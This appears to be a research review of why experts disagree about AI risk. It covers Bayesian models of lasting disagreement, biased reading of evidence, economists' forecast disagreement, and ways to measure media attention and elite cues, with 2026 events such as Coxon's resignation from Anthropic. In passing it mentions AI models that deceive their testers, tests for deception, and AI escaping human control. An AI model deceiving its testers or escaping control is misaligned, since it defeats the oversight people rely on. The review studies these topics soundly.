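More disclosures might not resolve Ana and Ben's disagreement. The 1962 theorem concerns predictions about future evidence, so in time they should agree on how often labs will disclose misbehaviour. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that people can agree on how often something happens and still disagree about what it shows. If disclosures turn out to be common, Ana can conclude that alignment is hard while Ben concludes that oversight is good.

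Their paper shows that this can happen with surprisingly little doubt about the evidence. Suppose two people watch a long series of test results, each of which points towards a claim or against it. One starts out giving the claim a probability of one third, and the other gives it two thirds. The first is 99% sure that the tests point to the truth between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time, while the second is 99% sure that they do so between 71.5% and 72.5% of the time. Each leaves a 1% chance that the tests are worthless, in which case any pattern of results is equally likely.

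Suppose that in the long run 70% of the results favour the claim. The first person becomes almost certain that it is true. The second expected 72% or 28%, so they decide that the tests are worthless and return to their starting belief of two thirds. The two people's beliefs end up at least a third apart whatever the long-run share is. Each of them also expects this from the start, because each is nearly sure that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

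People revise their trust in a test based on its results. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue in every building in the country would suggest a faulty instrument. Similarly, if every AI model, even very simple ones, failed a test for deception, many researchers would start to doubt the test.

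How long such doubts sustain disagreement depends on how the doubts are distributed. In one standard case, Acemoglu and colleagues find that disagreement can last if the distributions have thick tails, meaning that people find large surprises fairly plausible, but dies out if the tails are thin, as in a bell curve.

This extreme version probably isn't what divides AI experts, because it takes thousands of results to tell a rate of 70% from one of 72%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when doubts are this small, people's beliefs spend a long time close together before the finer differences take over. Experts on AI risk have far fewer than thousands of comparable events, but their doubts about what each event means are also much larger. The result does mean that several years of narrowing estimates wouldn't guarantee that experts were heading for agreement.

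### Reading evidence to fit a belief

Ana and Ben reason correctly, given what they believe about labs. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) describes people who reason almost correctly. Some of the evidence they see is clear, and some is ambiguous. A perfect reasoner would remember the ambiguous evidence as ambiguous and give it no weight. These people use their existing beliefs to decide what it probably shows as soon as they see it, and they remember only that interpretation.

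In the paper's example, a clear result points to the truth two times in three, so it doubles or halves a person's odds that a claim is true. One person initially gives a true claim a probability of 75%, and another gives it 25%. Both then see the same first seven results, of which three clearly support the claim, one clearly opposes it and three are ambiguous.

| Treatment of ambiguous results | Person who began at 75% | Person who began at 25% |
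|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 92% | 57% |
| Read to fit the person's current belief | 99% | 14% |

The clear evidence favours the claim by four to one, but the doubter ends up doubting it more than before. Each interpretation affects how a person reads later evidence, so early evidence counts for more. If AI experts behave like this, two researchers with the same outlook could end up with very different views because one first looked into AI risk in an alarming month and the other in a quiet one.

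Fryer and colleagues tested the idea on more than 600 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants gave their views on climate change and the death penalty, read summaries of real research, rated whether each summary supported one side or the other, and gave their views again. Those with the most extreme opposing views rated the same summaries 0.8 standard deviations apart.

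More than half of the participants also moved away from the average opinion on at least one of the two topics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about three in four people would do so if their answers always drifted a little at random. The spread of opinions is more informative, and it increased significantly on climate change but not on the death penalty. The participants were also members of the public, who may be quicker than specialists to see an ambiguous study as support for their views.

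People can also choose evidence that is likely to agree with them. In Nimark and Sundaresan's model (*Inattention and belief polarization*, 2019), learning takes effort, and rational people pick sources that tend to reinforce what they already believe. Over time, people who start out identical in the model can form two groups with beliefs at opposite extremes.

A small example shows why a rational expert might choose a source that leans toward their existing view. Suppose an expert has time for only one of two newsletters. The cautious one never raises a false alarm but misses half of all real dangers. The alarmist one never misses a real danger but raises the alarm half of the time when there is none. An expert who puts the danger at 10% and wants to be right as often as possible will be right 95% of the time with the cautious newsletter. The alarmist newsletter is useless to this expert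 because its warnings would raise the estimate only to 18%, too little to change the verdict. An expert at 90% should choose the alarmist newsletter for the same reason. Most of the time, both will read what they expected, and their estimates will move from 10% to about 5% and from 90% to about 95%.

This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the sceptical expert thinks that missing a real danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarmist newsletter becomes the better choice. Many people would say that about missing a risk of extinction, so experts may be less drawn to sources that agree with them on AI risk than on everyday questions.

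Nimark and Sundaresan also find that the surer people are, the less they choose to learn, and that people who are sure enough learn nothing. An expert who puts the danger at 1% is right 99% of the time without reading anything, and the cautious newsletter would raise that only to 99.5%. A wave of publicity might therefore not change the views of people at either extreme. The strength of this effect depends on how the model measures the cost of information. Experiments give some support to the general idea. Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli (2024), in *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents*, found systematic polarization in a laboratory when people chose which information to get. Berlin School of Economics' *When Confidence Limits Attention* describes a study in which people ignored useful information partly because they overestimated how accurate their own beliefs were.

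### Experts with the same facts

Economists have long suspected that professionals interpret the same announcement differently, because so many shares change hands after public news. If every trader drew the same conclusion from a company's results, the price would adjust and few people would have a reason to trade. *Differences of Opinion Make a Horse Race* (Harris and Raviv, 1993) therefore models traders who start with the same beliefs and receive the same information but interpret it differently, which is called differential interpretation.

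Kandel and Pearson (1995) found in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets* that neither trading around public announcements nor stockbrokers' analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts fit the assumption that everyone interprets news identically. Bamber, Barron and Stober later found support in *Differential interpretations and trading volume* for their argument that heavy trading with little price change is a sign that traders interpret the news differently. The equivalent for AI risk would be a survey in which individual estimates change a lot but the average hardly changes. After the first disclosure, for example, Ana's estimate nearly doubles and Ben's almost halves, but their average only rises from 10% to 12%.

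Analysts and traders may still have private information. *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2019; final version 2022) avoided much of this problem by giving everyone the same facts. The roughly 1,500 experts in the study were people who had presented or discussed papers at leading macroeconomics conferences, participants in a worldwide survey of economists, and a third group made up largely of PhD students and recent authors in top journals.

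Each expert saw the current US unemployment and inflation rates and then considered two of four hypothetical shocks. About 1,100 of them forecast both rates for the next 12 months, once assuming nothing unusual happened and once assuming the shock occurred. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect the expert expects from the shock, whether or not the expert was already pessimistic about the economy. The scenarios also kept the shocks from signaling anything else about the economy. In the interest-rate scenario, for example, the Federal Reserve raises its rate even though its view of the economy hasn't changed. The table shows the most common prediction for each shock and the share of experts who made it.

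| Shock | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price rises by $30 a barrel | Rises (65%) | Rises (84%) |
| Government spends more on defence | Falls (80%) | Rises (80%) |
| Interest rate rises by half a point | Rises (72%) | Falls (about 70%) |
| Income taxes rise by one point | Rises (69%) | Falls (68%) |

These shocks are among the most studied in macroeconomics, yet between a sixth and a third of the experts disagreed with the majority about the direction of each effect. For the interest-rate rise, 15% expected unemployment to fall, and only 55% gave the textbook answer of higher unemployment and lower inflation.

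Some of this disagreement may be due to carelessness. The median expert at the conferences finished the survey in five minutes, and the predicted effects were small enough that a slip on the answer scale could turn a rise into a fall. On average, experts expected the interest-rate rise to lower inflation by only 0.15 points. But a third of them are unlikely to have made this mistake.

Andre and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from which mechanism a person happens to think of. They asked 375 experts, and a separate sample of households, what they had been thinking about. Experts mostly mentioned textbook mechanisms, such as higher interest rates discouraging investment. Households more often thought of companies passing on higher borrowing costs in their prices, so that a rate rise would increase inflation. When the researchers steered some households towards thinking about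 demand, those households lowered their inflation forecasts.

The researchers didn't run that experiment on experts, so it is unclear how easily a prompt would sway them. But if experts respond similarly, media coverage could change their estimates by bringing one mechanism to mind, without giving them any new evidence. A month of stories about AI systems that deceive their testers would make deception the first thing many people thought of. Whether this narrowed or widened the spread of estimates would depend on whether everyone had seen the same stories.

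### Forecasts of the distant future

Forecasters disagree about the distant future, although in the simplest friction models they should agree, because they all fall back on the same long-run average. *Fundamental Disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2013) used a US survey of about 50 firms, from broker-dealers to economic consultancies. Since 1986, the survey has collected forecasts as far as 6 to 11 years ahead. Disagreement was measured as the gap between the averages of the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts.

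At the longest horizon, the firms still disagreed about every variable the researchers examined. As the firms forecast further ahead, their disagreement about economic growth shrank, their disagreement about inflation stayed roughly the same, and their disagreement about the Federal Reserve's interest rate grew, even though anyone can look up today's rate. Patton and Timmermann had looked only two years ahead.

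Andrade and colleagues show that a friction model can also produce disagreement about the distant future if forecasters are unsure whether a change in the economy is temporary or permanent, and if they take into account how growth, inflation and interest rates affect one another. People who receive different noisy signals then disagree about where the economy will settle, even though they share one model of how it works. So a wide spread in long-range AI forecasts wouldn't by itself prove that experts interpret evidence differently.

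Even with these features, the friction models failed to match how much long-range disagreement rose and fell over the years. This is a serious gap for AI risk, where the question is what makes disagreement change.

One argument against lasting differences in interpretation is that forecasters with better models of the economy should beat the average forecast year after year, and Andrade and colleagues note that nobody reliably does. This is a fair point about economists, who see the outcomes of their forecasts every few months and can correct a bad model. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get no such correction, so a poor way of reading the evidence could last much longer.

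### How to tell the explanations apart

In information-friction models, people who have taken in the same evidence draw the same lesson from it. Everyone who reads a disclosure should then shift their estimate in the same direction on a yes-or-no question such as extinction. Researchers could test this by surveying a panel of AI experts shortly before and after a lab publishes an incident report, and asking who has read it.

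If experts disagree because some are slower to take in news, those who have read a report will shift their views in the same direction while the others' views stay put, and the gap between the two groups will close as the others catch up. If the experts who have read the report shift in opposite directions, they are interpreting it differently. The experts who haven't read it would show how much answers vary by chance. A change in the overall spread of views couldn't show which explanation is right, since the spread can grow under either.

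However, experts can interpret the same news differently because they have seen different evidence beforehand. Ben may trust oversight because he has watched a lab's monitoring team, and Ana might agree with him if she had seen the same thing. Andre and colleagues face this problem too, because they could give every economist the same facts about the economy but not the same training and experience.

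It is also hard to tell an honest difference in interpretation from a biased one after the event. Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can really reject Bayesian reasoning, because people might hold background beliefs that would justify almost any response. The remedy is to ask experts in advance what they would conclude if a disclosure came and if none did. By Ana's own figures, a year without a disclosure should lower her estimate from 10% to 7.7%. Ben, who finds disclosures reassuring, should raise his to 11.9% after a quiet year. If he says a quiet year would reassure him too, his estimate would fall whatever happened, which no consistent set of beliefs allows.

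## How are media attention and the influence of prominent voices measured?

A panel survey can show how experts react to a single incident report. To explain how disagreement changes over several years, researchers also need a record of how much attention AI risk received and what prominent people said about it. Researchers cannot observe attention directly, so they count things that tend to accompany it, such as newspaper articles, web searches, social-media views and survey answers.

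### Building a newspaper index

A media salience index usually starts as the share of a newspaper's articles that deal with a subject. The researcher chooses one or more outlets and a list of search terms, counts the matching articles, and divides by the total number those outlets published in the same period. If a newspaper runs 60 articles on AI risk out of 3,000 one month and 60 out of 2,400 the next, the count is the same but the share rises from 2% to 2.5%.

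The last step, standardising, puts different outlets on a common scale:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \bar x}{s}$$

Here $x_t$ is the share in month $t$, $\bar x$ is the outlet's average monthly share, and $s$ is the standard deviation of its monthly shares. If the newspaper above averages 1.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the two months have scores of 1 and 2. The researcher can then average the scores of several outlets without letting a technology site, where half the articles mention AI, outweigh a general newspaper.

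Standardising means that new data change old scores. Suppose the share is 1% for three months and 3% in the fourth. The fourth month scores 1.7, a clear spike. If the share then jumps to 15% in the fifth month, the fourth month's score drops to −0.2, slightly below average. So the warnings of 2023 could count as a burst of attention in a study that ends in 2025 but as a quiet spell in one that includes September 2026.

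*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) measures press coverage of AI risk as the share of Wall Street Journal articles that contain at least one of 33 AI terms, such as "machine learning" or "chatbot", and at least one of 139 words for risk, such as "threat" or "fear". The AI terms leave out "LLM" because it is also the name of a law degree. Of the 387,051 articles the newspaper published from 2016 to 2025, 7,787 met both conditions. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most steeply after 2022. This appears to be the only published index of AI-risk coverage in the press that runs to the end of 2025, and none appears to reach September 2026.

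The search terms matched many irrelevant articles. A program sorted the articles into 18 topics, and Shen reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each, with an AI model as a second reader. Only 165 of these 360 articles discussed a harm that AI causes or might cause. One false match was a story about Harvard's endowment, in which the threats came from the government and AI came up only in a remark from MIT. Another was about Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Searching only headlines would avoid many false matches, but it would miss a report on the Hollywood actors' strike that has a full paragraph on AI replacing writers.

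Shen discarded four topics that had little to do with AI risk, but the yearly shares come from the keyword search alone and probably overstate the rise. Business news often uses words like "risk" and "worry", so as more articles mention AI in passing, more of them will match the search by accident.

It helps to count news about products separately from news about risk. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) does this for companies' annual reports. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of reports that mentioned adopting AI rose from 13.8% to 22.5%, while the share that mentioned its risks rose only from 2.8% to 4.8%. A count of all AI mentions would have shown a rise that was mostly about adoption. Risk mentions then doubled to 9.8% in 2023 and reached 41.2% in 2025. These figures lag behind events, because most of the 2023 reports covered financial years that ended in 2022.

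Even an accurate count of AI-risk articles is a poor measure of attention to catastrophic risk. Shen compared the 50 most common words in each remaining broad topic with the definitions of the seven categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of ways AI could do harm. The category for safety failures, which includes AI systems escaping human control, got a weight of zero, although the sample contains a story headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". A few extinction stories have little effect on the most common words in a topic dominated by terms like "google" and "chatgpt". The index mostly measures coverage of jobs, data security and misuse.

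### Volume, tone and variety

Media coverage varies in volume (how much there is), tone (how alarming or reassuring it is), and variety (how many different things it covers). Shen's index measures only volume, but variety may matter more for expert disagreement. In the noisy-information model, evidence that everyone shares narrows disagreement, while evidence particular to each person can widen it. A month when every outlet covers the same disclosure should therefore affect disagreement differently from a month when each covers a different one, even if the number of articles is the same.

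A simple measure of variety takes the share $p_i$ of coverage that goes to each of $k$ stories and calculates

$$\text{variety} = \frac{1}{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_k^2}$$

The variety of coverage is 1 if one story takes all of it, 4 if four stories share it equally, and about 1.9 if one story takes 70% and three take 10% each. To measure tone, a researcher can sort articles into warnings, reassurances and neutral reports, then subtract the share of reassurances from the share of warnings. Researchers usually code a sample by hand and check whether software gives the same answers before using it to code the rest.

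Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, did this kind of sorting on a large scale. They used GDELT, a free database that tracks online news around the world, to find articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 40 AI-related terms. The search returned 921,057 links. To exclude news aggregators and press-release services, the researchers kept only outlets on a curated list, which left 178,172. They could download only 31,252 of those, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. GDELT is much broader than a single newspaper, but a sample like this one underrepresents the subscription papers that many professionals read.

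Of the articles that could be read, 12,385, or about 40%, described some harm from AI. In the US sample, 37.3% of articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% covered deliberate misuse, and 20.0% covered safety failures. On safety failures, left-leaning US outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI wiping out humanity or escaping control. Readers of the two kinds of outlet could therefore both have read a lot about "AI safety" but learned about different dangers.

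The meaning of search terms also drifts over time. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A researcher using those searches to track worry about catastrophe would have mistaken the jump for growing fear of catastrophe. Researchers can guard against this by re-reading a sample of matching articles every year and publishing the share that still concerns the original subject.

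Syndication inflates article counts because many outlets run the same story. On September 10, 2026, Fortune published an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026) on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) had opened with the same sentence the day before. Counting links would give two articles, although one reporter wrote the text. Software can find copies by matching the wording, but it won't catch translations or retellings. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, for example, is a Romanian retelling of a New York Times essay about fears of the apocalypse.

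Whether to remove duplicates depends on the aim of the count. The Associated Press report should count once in a measure of how much new information journalists produced, but each copy should count separately in a measure of how many people could have come across the report, because each copy reached different readers.

### Public and professional attention

The public and professionals learn about a subject in different ways, so a single index of attention rarely suits both. *Inflation, Attention and Expectations* (Briand, Marcellino and Stevanovic, 2025) builds one for each. For the public, it uses Google Trends, on the grounds that people who worry about inflation look it up. Google divides the number of US searches for "inflation" each month by all US searches that month, then rescales the results so that the highest month equals 100. For professionals, the paper uses the share of Wall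 Street Journal headlines containing a word that begins with "inflat".

Using both indices, the 2025 paper found that professional forecasters took in news more fully when attention was high. But labeling the indices "public" and "professional" is a matter of interpretation. An earlier paper, *The demand and supply of information about inflation*, used the same two kinds of data but called searches the demand for information and newspaper counts the supply. The 2025 results don't divide neatly between the two groups either. Both indices helped to explain households' expectations in one of two consumer surveys, but only the newspaper index helped to explain businesses' expectations.

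Neither index would suit AI experts well. Machine-learning researchers don't need to search Google to learn what AI is, and they won't find the technical arguments about loss of control in a business newspaper. A closer equivalent of the Journal index would be the share of papers at a leading conference that deal with catastrophic risk. It would be better still to ask members of a panel survey how many hours they had spent on the subject since the last round. The European Central Bank's *Monitoring attention to inflation in the news* (2025) similarly treats survey questions as a direct measure of consumers' attention and news coverage as an indirect one. News coverage, however, can be measured daily and for past periods.

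The ECB's work also shows why an index should keep its sub-topics separate. The bank reported that in 2025 attention to overall inflation eased and attention to energy prices returned to normal, but attention to food prices stayed high. An index of attention to "AI risk" could likewise stay flat while coverage of jobs rose and coverage of extinction fell.

### Searches, views and survey answers

Google Trends has two weaknesses that matter more for searches about extinction than for searches about inflation. It uses a random sample of searches, so results can change with the download date. This makes little difference for a common word like "inflation", but for a rare phrase the noise can be as large as the signal. The scale is also relative, so searches for a phrase can show as zero because people searched far more for another term on the same chart, or for the same phrase in a later month.

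Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the open letters of 2023. But people who worry about being killed by AI may not type the word "extinction". In September 2026, searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% from the month before, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*, which drew on a report from a company that makes a learning app. A 5,000% rise multiplies a number by 51, so searches could have gone from 2 in every 100 million to 102. Google Trends also shows the word "Breakout" instead of a percentage once growth passes 5,000%, so the figure may be that threshold and not a measurement.

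View counts on social media are quick and specific, but they measure how often a platform displayed a post. One person can generate several views, and a view doesn't mean that anyone read or believed the post. The count also depends on when someone checks it. Coxon posted on September 8, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than 115 million views the next day. On September 10, Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million, while another writer at the same magazine reported over 100 million. By September 13 the count was 169 million, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). To compare two posts fairly, a researcher would have to read both counts the same number of days after posting.

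Platforms also change. Twitter, now X, began showing view counts to everyone only in December 2022, and since then its owner's priorities and the way it chooses which posts to show have changed. A post that reached six million people in 2024 might have reached far more or fewer under the 2026 rules.

Surveys can measure salience by asking people to name or rank the most important problems facing their country. When Trippenbach and colleagues did this in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls at the time, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Many people will say a danger worries them when a pollster brings it up, but that doesn't show they think about it otherwise.

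The polls that followed Coxon's post mostly asked how concerned people were. On September 30, 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, the polling firm Public First had asked 2,064 American adults about the danger of AI destroying humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reported that 63% of Americans saw a serious threat, a total that includes the "moderate" answers and would be 37% without them.

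### Attention to AI risk since 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed within weeks. The letter and the statement drew heavy press coverage, but Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that they raised public interest in regulating AI. The researchers wanted to persuade campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, which gave them a reason to stress the failure of the letter and the statement.

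Other evidence suggests that public attention to AI grew slowly until 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews 413 people's predictions for 2025. The median forecast was about right on AI's test scores and too low on companies' revenue, but too high on how much the public would care about AI.

The table shows the reach of some prominent statements. The view counts for Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma, two safety researchers who resigned from AI companies, come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The figure for the entrepreneur Matt Shumer's post comes from Stewartson (2026), *AI could kill all humans!*, a newsletter by a fierce critic of such warnings.

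| Date | Statement | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | New York Times interview, no comparable count |
| May 2024 | Leike resigns from OpenAI | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Sharma resigns from Anthropic | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| February 2026 | Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening", on AI progress | Well over 100 million views |
| July 2026 | Staff of AI companies ask the US government to help pace AI development | More than 1,100 signatures |
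| September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | 169 million views by September 13 |

Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's, though the two made similar complaints and Coxon was much less well known. Lichtenberg suggests the difference was mostly due to the audience. Public opinion had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. People who already resented the AI industry over electricity bills may have been more receptive to the claim that it was dangerous. If so, part of the September spike in attention reflects anger about issues such as electricity bills rather than concern about extinction.

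Other prominent people also spoke about AI risk around the time of the post. The day before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then publicly backed Coxon. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, written when the post had more than 110 million views, Hubinger's support made Coxon's warning "vastly more explosive". Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and published an essay calling for a slower race, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported.

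People were also paying attention to AI offline. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* describes parents questioning a congressman about AI at a school hockey match and a pastor answering questions about it at Bible study. Daniel Roher, whose documentary on AI risk had less effect than he hoped when it came out in March, started getting calls from friends and family. These are anecdotes, but they concern people who don't appear in view counts.

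Critics also spoke up. President Trump called the fears a hoax. Yurii Nakonechnyi, the chief technology officer of a software company, told the Independent that much of the panic came from market dynamics and that superintelligence was still far off. Stewartson called the warnings "psyops". In November, when Amodei proposed legislation to slow the most advanced AI work, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape the rules in their own interest.

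### Measuring elite cues

Reach alone doesn't tell us which way prominent people were pushing. An elite cue is a public signal of position from a prominent person or body that others may use as a shortcut to an opinion. Researchers have measured such cues in debates like the one over climate change. They first settle who counts as prominent, ideally by a fixed rule, such as everyone whom major newspapers quoted on the subject more than five times that year. For each statement, they record its direction and, where possible, how many people it reached. They then calculate how one-sided the cues were:

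$$C = \frac{A - R}{A + R}$$

Here $A$ is the total weight of the warnings and $R$ the total weight of the reassurances. A value of 1 means that everyone warned, −1 that everyone reassured, and 0 that the two sides had equal weight. Because the value can be 0 whether both sides had a lot of weight or very little, researchers should also report $A + R$.

Fourteen people who spoke about AI risk in the autumn of 2026 serve as an illustration. Ten warned of danger or called for a slowdown: Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki, Amodei, Altman, Musk, Cruz, the senator Bernie Sanders, the UN's António Guterres, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. Four dismissed the alarm: Trump, Nakonechnyi, Stewartson and the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman. The second row of the table uses the 169 million views of Coxon's statement and an assumed 5 million views for each of the other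 statements.

| Speakers and weights | Warnings | Reassurances | One-sidedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fourteen, equal weight | 10 | 4 | 0.43 |
| All fourteen, weighted by views | 214 million | 20 million | 0.83 |
| AI researchers only (Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki, Christiano) | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Republican politicians only (Cruz, Trump) | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The score depends almost entirely on who is on the list and how much weight each person gets. Adding one prominent sceptic, such as Yann LeCun, would lower the researchers' score from 1.00 to 0.60. If people are weighted by views, a single viral post can outweigh everything else. View counts on X also miss the people who hear a president's statement through television and newspapers. The sensible choice of people and weights depends on whose opinions might change. AI researchers, for example, are probably influenced more by other AI researchers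 than by a senator.

Recording whether a statement presents AI as more or less dangerous is harder than it looks. In the post with the estimate above 10%, Hubinger also called the risk from present models low. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* gives both remarks, but coding only the estimate would miss half the message. Sacks attacked a policy, not the claim that AI is dangerous, so the remark should count as neutral on risk.

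News reports about what experts think can be cues too. The story about the "freakout" describes the view that AI will cause human extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. Yet in Grace and colleagues' survey, more than a third of the AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. Both can be true, because a researcher can think extinction could happen without believing it will. Recording each speaker's probability, where they give one, avoids confusing the two claims. Hinton's 10–20% and Musk's "as high as 20%" are easier to compare than verbal descriptions of the risk.

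It is also unclear how many separate cues there were. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". They may have been giving independent judgments, or they may have spoken only because Coxon had. Lichtenberg describes the second possibility as an information cascade, in which people who see others endorse a belief give less weight to their own evidence. A chain of endorsements then looks like much stronger evidence than it is. A careful count would treat replies to one post as a single cue, then check whether the results change when each reply counts separately.

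Audiences may also discount a warning if the speaker gains from it. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes self-interest a less likely motive. Hubinger still worked there, and some people took his post for marketing shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Researchers could record what each speaker stood to gain or lose, but there is no agreed way to weight this when measuring influence.

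Studies of experts face another problem, because prominent voices such as Hubinger and Christiano might also be surveyed as experts. If the cue index is built from their public warnings and the measured spread of expert opinion includes their survey answers, the two series will move together even if nobody has influenced anybody. A study would need to leave the speakers out of its panel, or at least check that the result holds without them.

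## What happened to disagreement among economic forecasters when attention rose?

Economists can study the link between attention and disagreement by comparing decades of professional forecasts with decades of news coverage, which AI researchers can't do yet. But only two of the main studies measured disagreement itself. One found that news coverage did not affect disagreement among professionals, and the other found that natural disasters reduced disagreement among less active forecasters. Other studies measured how quickly forecasters take in news, which affects disagreement only indirectly.

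### Inflation news in Germany

In *The Role of Media for Inflation Forecast Disagreement*, Lamla and Maag (2012) compared German households with professional forecasters to see whether the spread of inflation forecasts within each group changed with media coverage of consumer prices. In their model, coverage can affect the spread by changing what people know or how they forecast. For example, someone who normally expects last year's inflation to continue might switch to a professional forecast after a run of alarming stories.

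Disagreement among professional forecasters depended mainly on the inflation rate and how volatile it was, not on coverage. Households' disagreement rose or fell with coverage and responded much less to inflation itself.

The household result is less certain than it looks, because an earlier version of the paper reached a different one. In *The role of media for inflation forecast disagreement*, Maag and Lamla (2009) found that the tone of coverage mattered to households but its volume and variety did not. They measured variety by entropy, which is zero when every story has the same content and rises as coverage divides more evenly among different kinds of story.

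| Feature of the coverage | Households, 2009 version | Households, 2012 version | Professionals, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | No effect | Matters, especially for news of rising inflation | No effect |
| Variety | No effect | Matters | No effect |
| Tone | Matters | Matters through news of rising inflation | No effect |

Both versions study the same two groups, so the change probably comes from how Lamla and Maag measured or modeled the coverage. A result that depends on such choices is weak evidence of how publicity affects lay opinion. The finding for professionals held in both versions.

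Professional forecasters may not respond to news stories because they already follow the official statistics the stories report. Cornand and Hubert (2022), in *Information Frictions Across Various Types of Inflation Expectations*, found that these forecasters revise their inflation forecasts more often than households do, but less often than policymakers. A finding of no effect doesn't rule out a small one. News coverage also tends to increase when inflation does, so their effects are hard to separate.

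AI safety researchers are probably like the German professionals, while machine-learning researchers who don't follow AI risk may be closer to the households.

### Measuring how slowly forecasters learn

Coverage might change how fast professionals learn even if it doesn't change how much they disagree. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) developed a way to measure the delay in learning, which they call information rigidity, from the average forecast and the eventual outcome.

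Suppose the average forecast of next year's inflation is 2%, and news arrives that would lead anyone who studied it to predict 4.5%. If 40% of forecasters study it this quarter, the average rises to 3%. If inflation then turns out to be 4.5%, the average rose by 1 point but was still 1.5 points too low, so the remaining error is 1.5 times the revision. That ratio is the share of forecasters who didn't update, 60%, divided by the share who did, 40%.

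In general, if a share $\lambda$ of forecasters fails to update in each period and $F_t$ is the average forecast at time $t$, then

$$\text{outcome} - F_t = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{unpredictable error}$$

If everyone learned everything at once, $\lambda$ would be zero and nobody could predict the average error from the latest revision. The equation also holds in the noisy-information model, where $\lambda$ is the weight people give their old forecast.

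Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the method to American professional forecasts of inflation from 1969 to 2010. On average, forecasters updated every six to seven months. In the noisy-information version, they gave new evidence less than half the weight it would get under full information. The results were similar for academics, commercial banks and non-financial businesses, so forecasters probably weren't just shading their published numbers to protect their reputations.

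Rigidity fell through the volatile 1970s and early 1980s, reached a low around 1983–84 and rose again as the economy calmed down. It also fell substantially a few quarters into a recession. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, forecasters took in economic news with little of the usual delay. This fits the idea that people learn faster when they have more reason to follow a subject. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko inferred attention from events rather than measuring it, and recessions change many things besides attention.

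### Disagreement as a test between models

In a 2008 paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko also used disagreement to distinguish between the models of learning, by estimating how forecast errors and disagreement each respond to economic shocks. The sticky-information model predicts that disagreement rises after a shock, because some forecasters have reacted and others haven't, and that it rises more after a bigger shock.

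In the basic noisy-information model, a shock doesn't change disagreement. Forecasters all give new evidence the same weight, so their forecasts shift by the same amount on average and stay as far apart as before. But if some forecasters have more precise signals, they will react more strongly, and a large shock will spread forecasts out in this model too.

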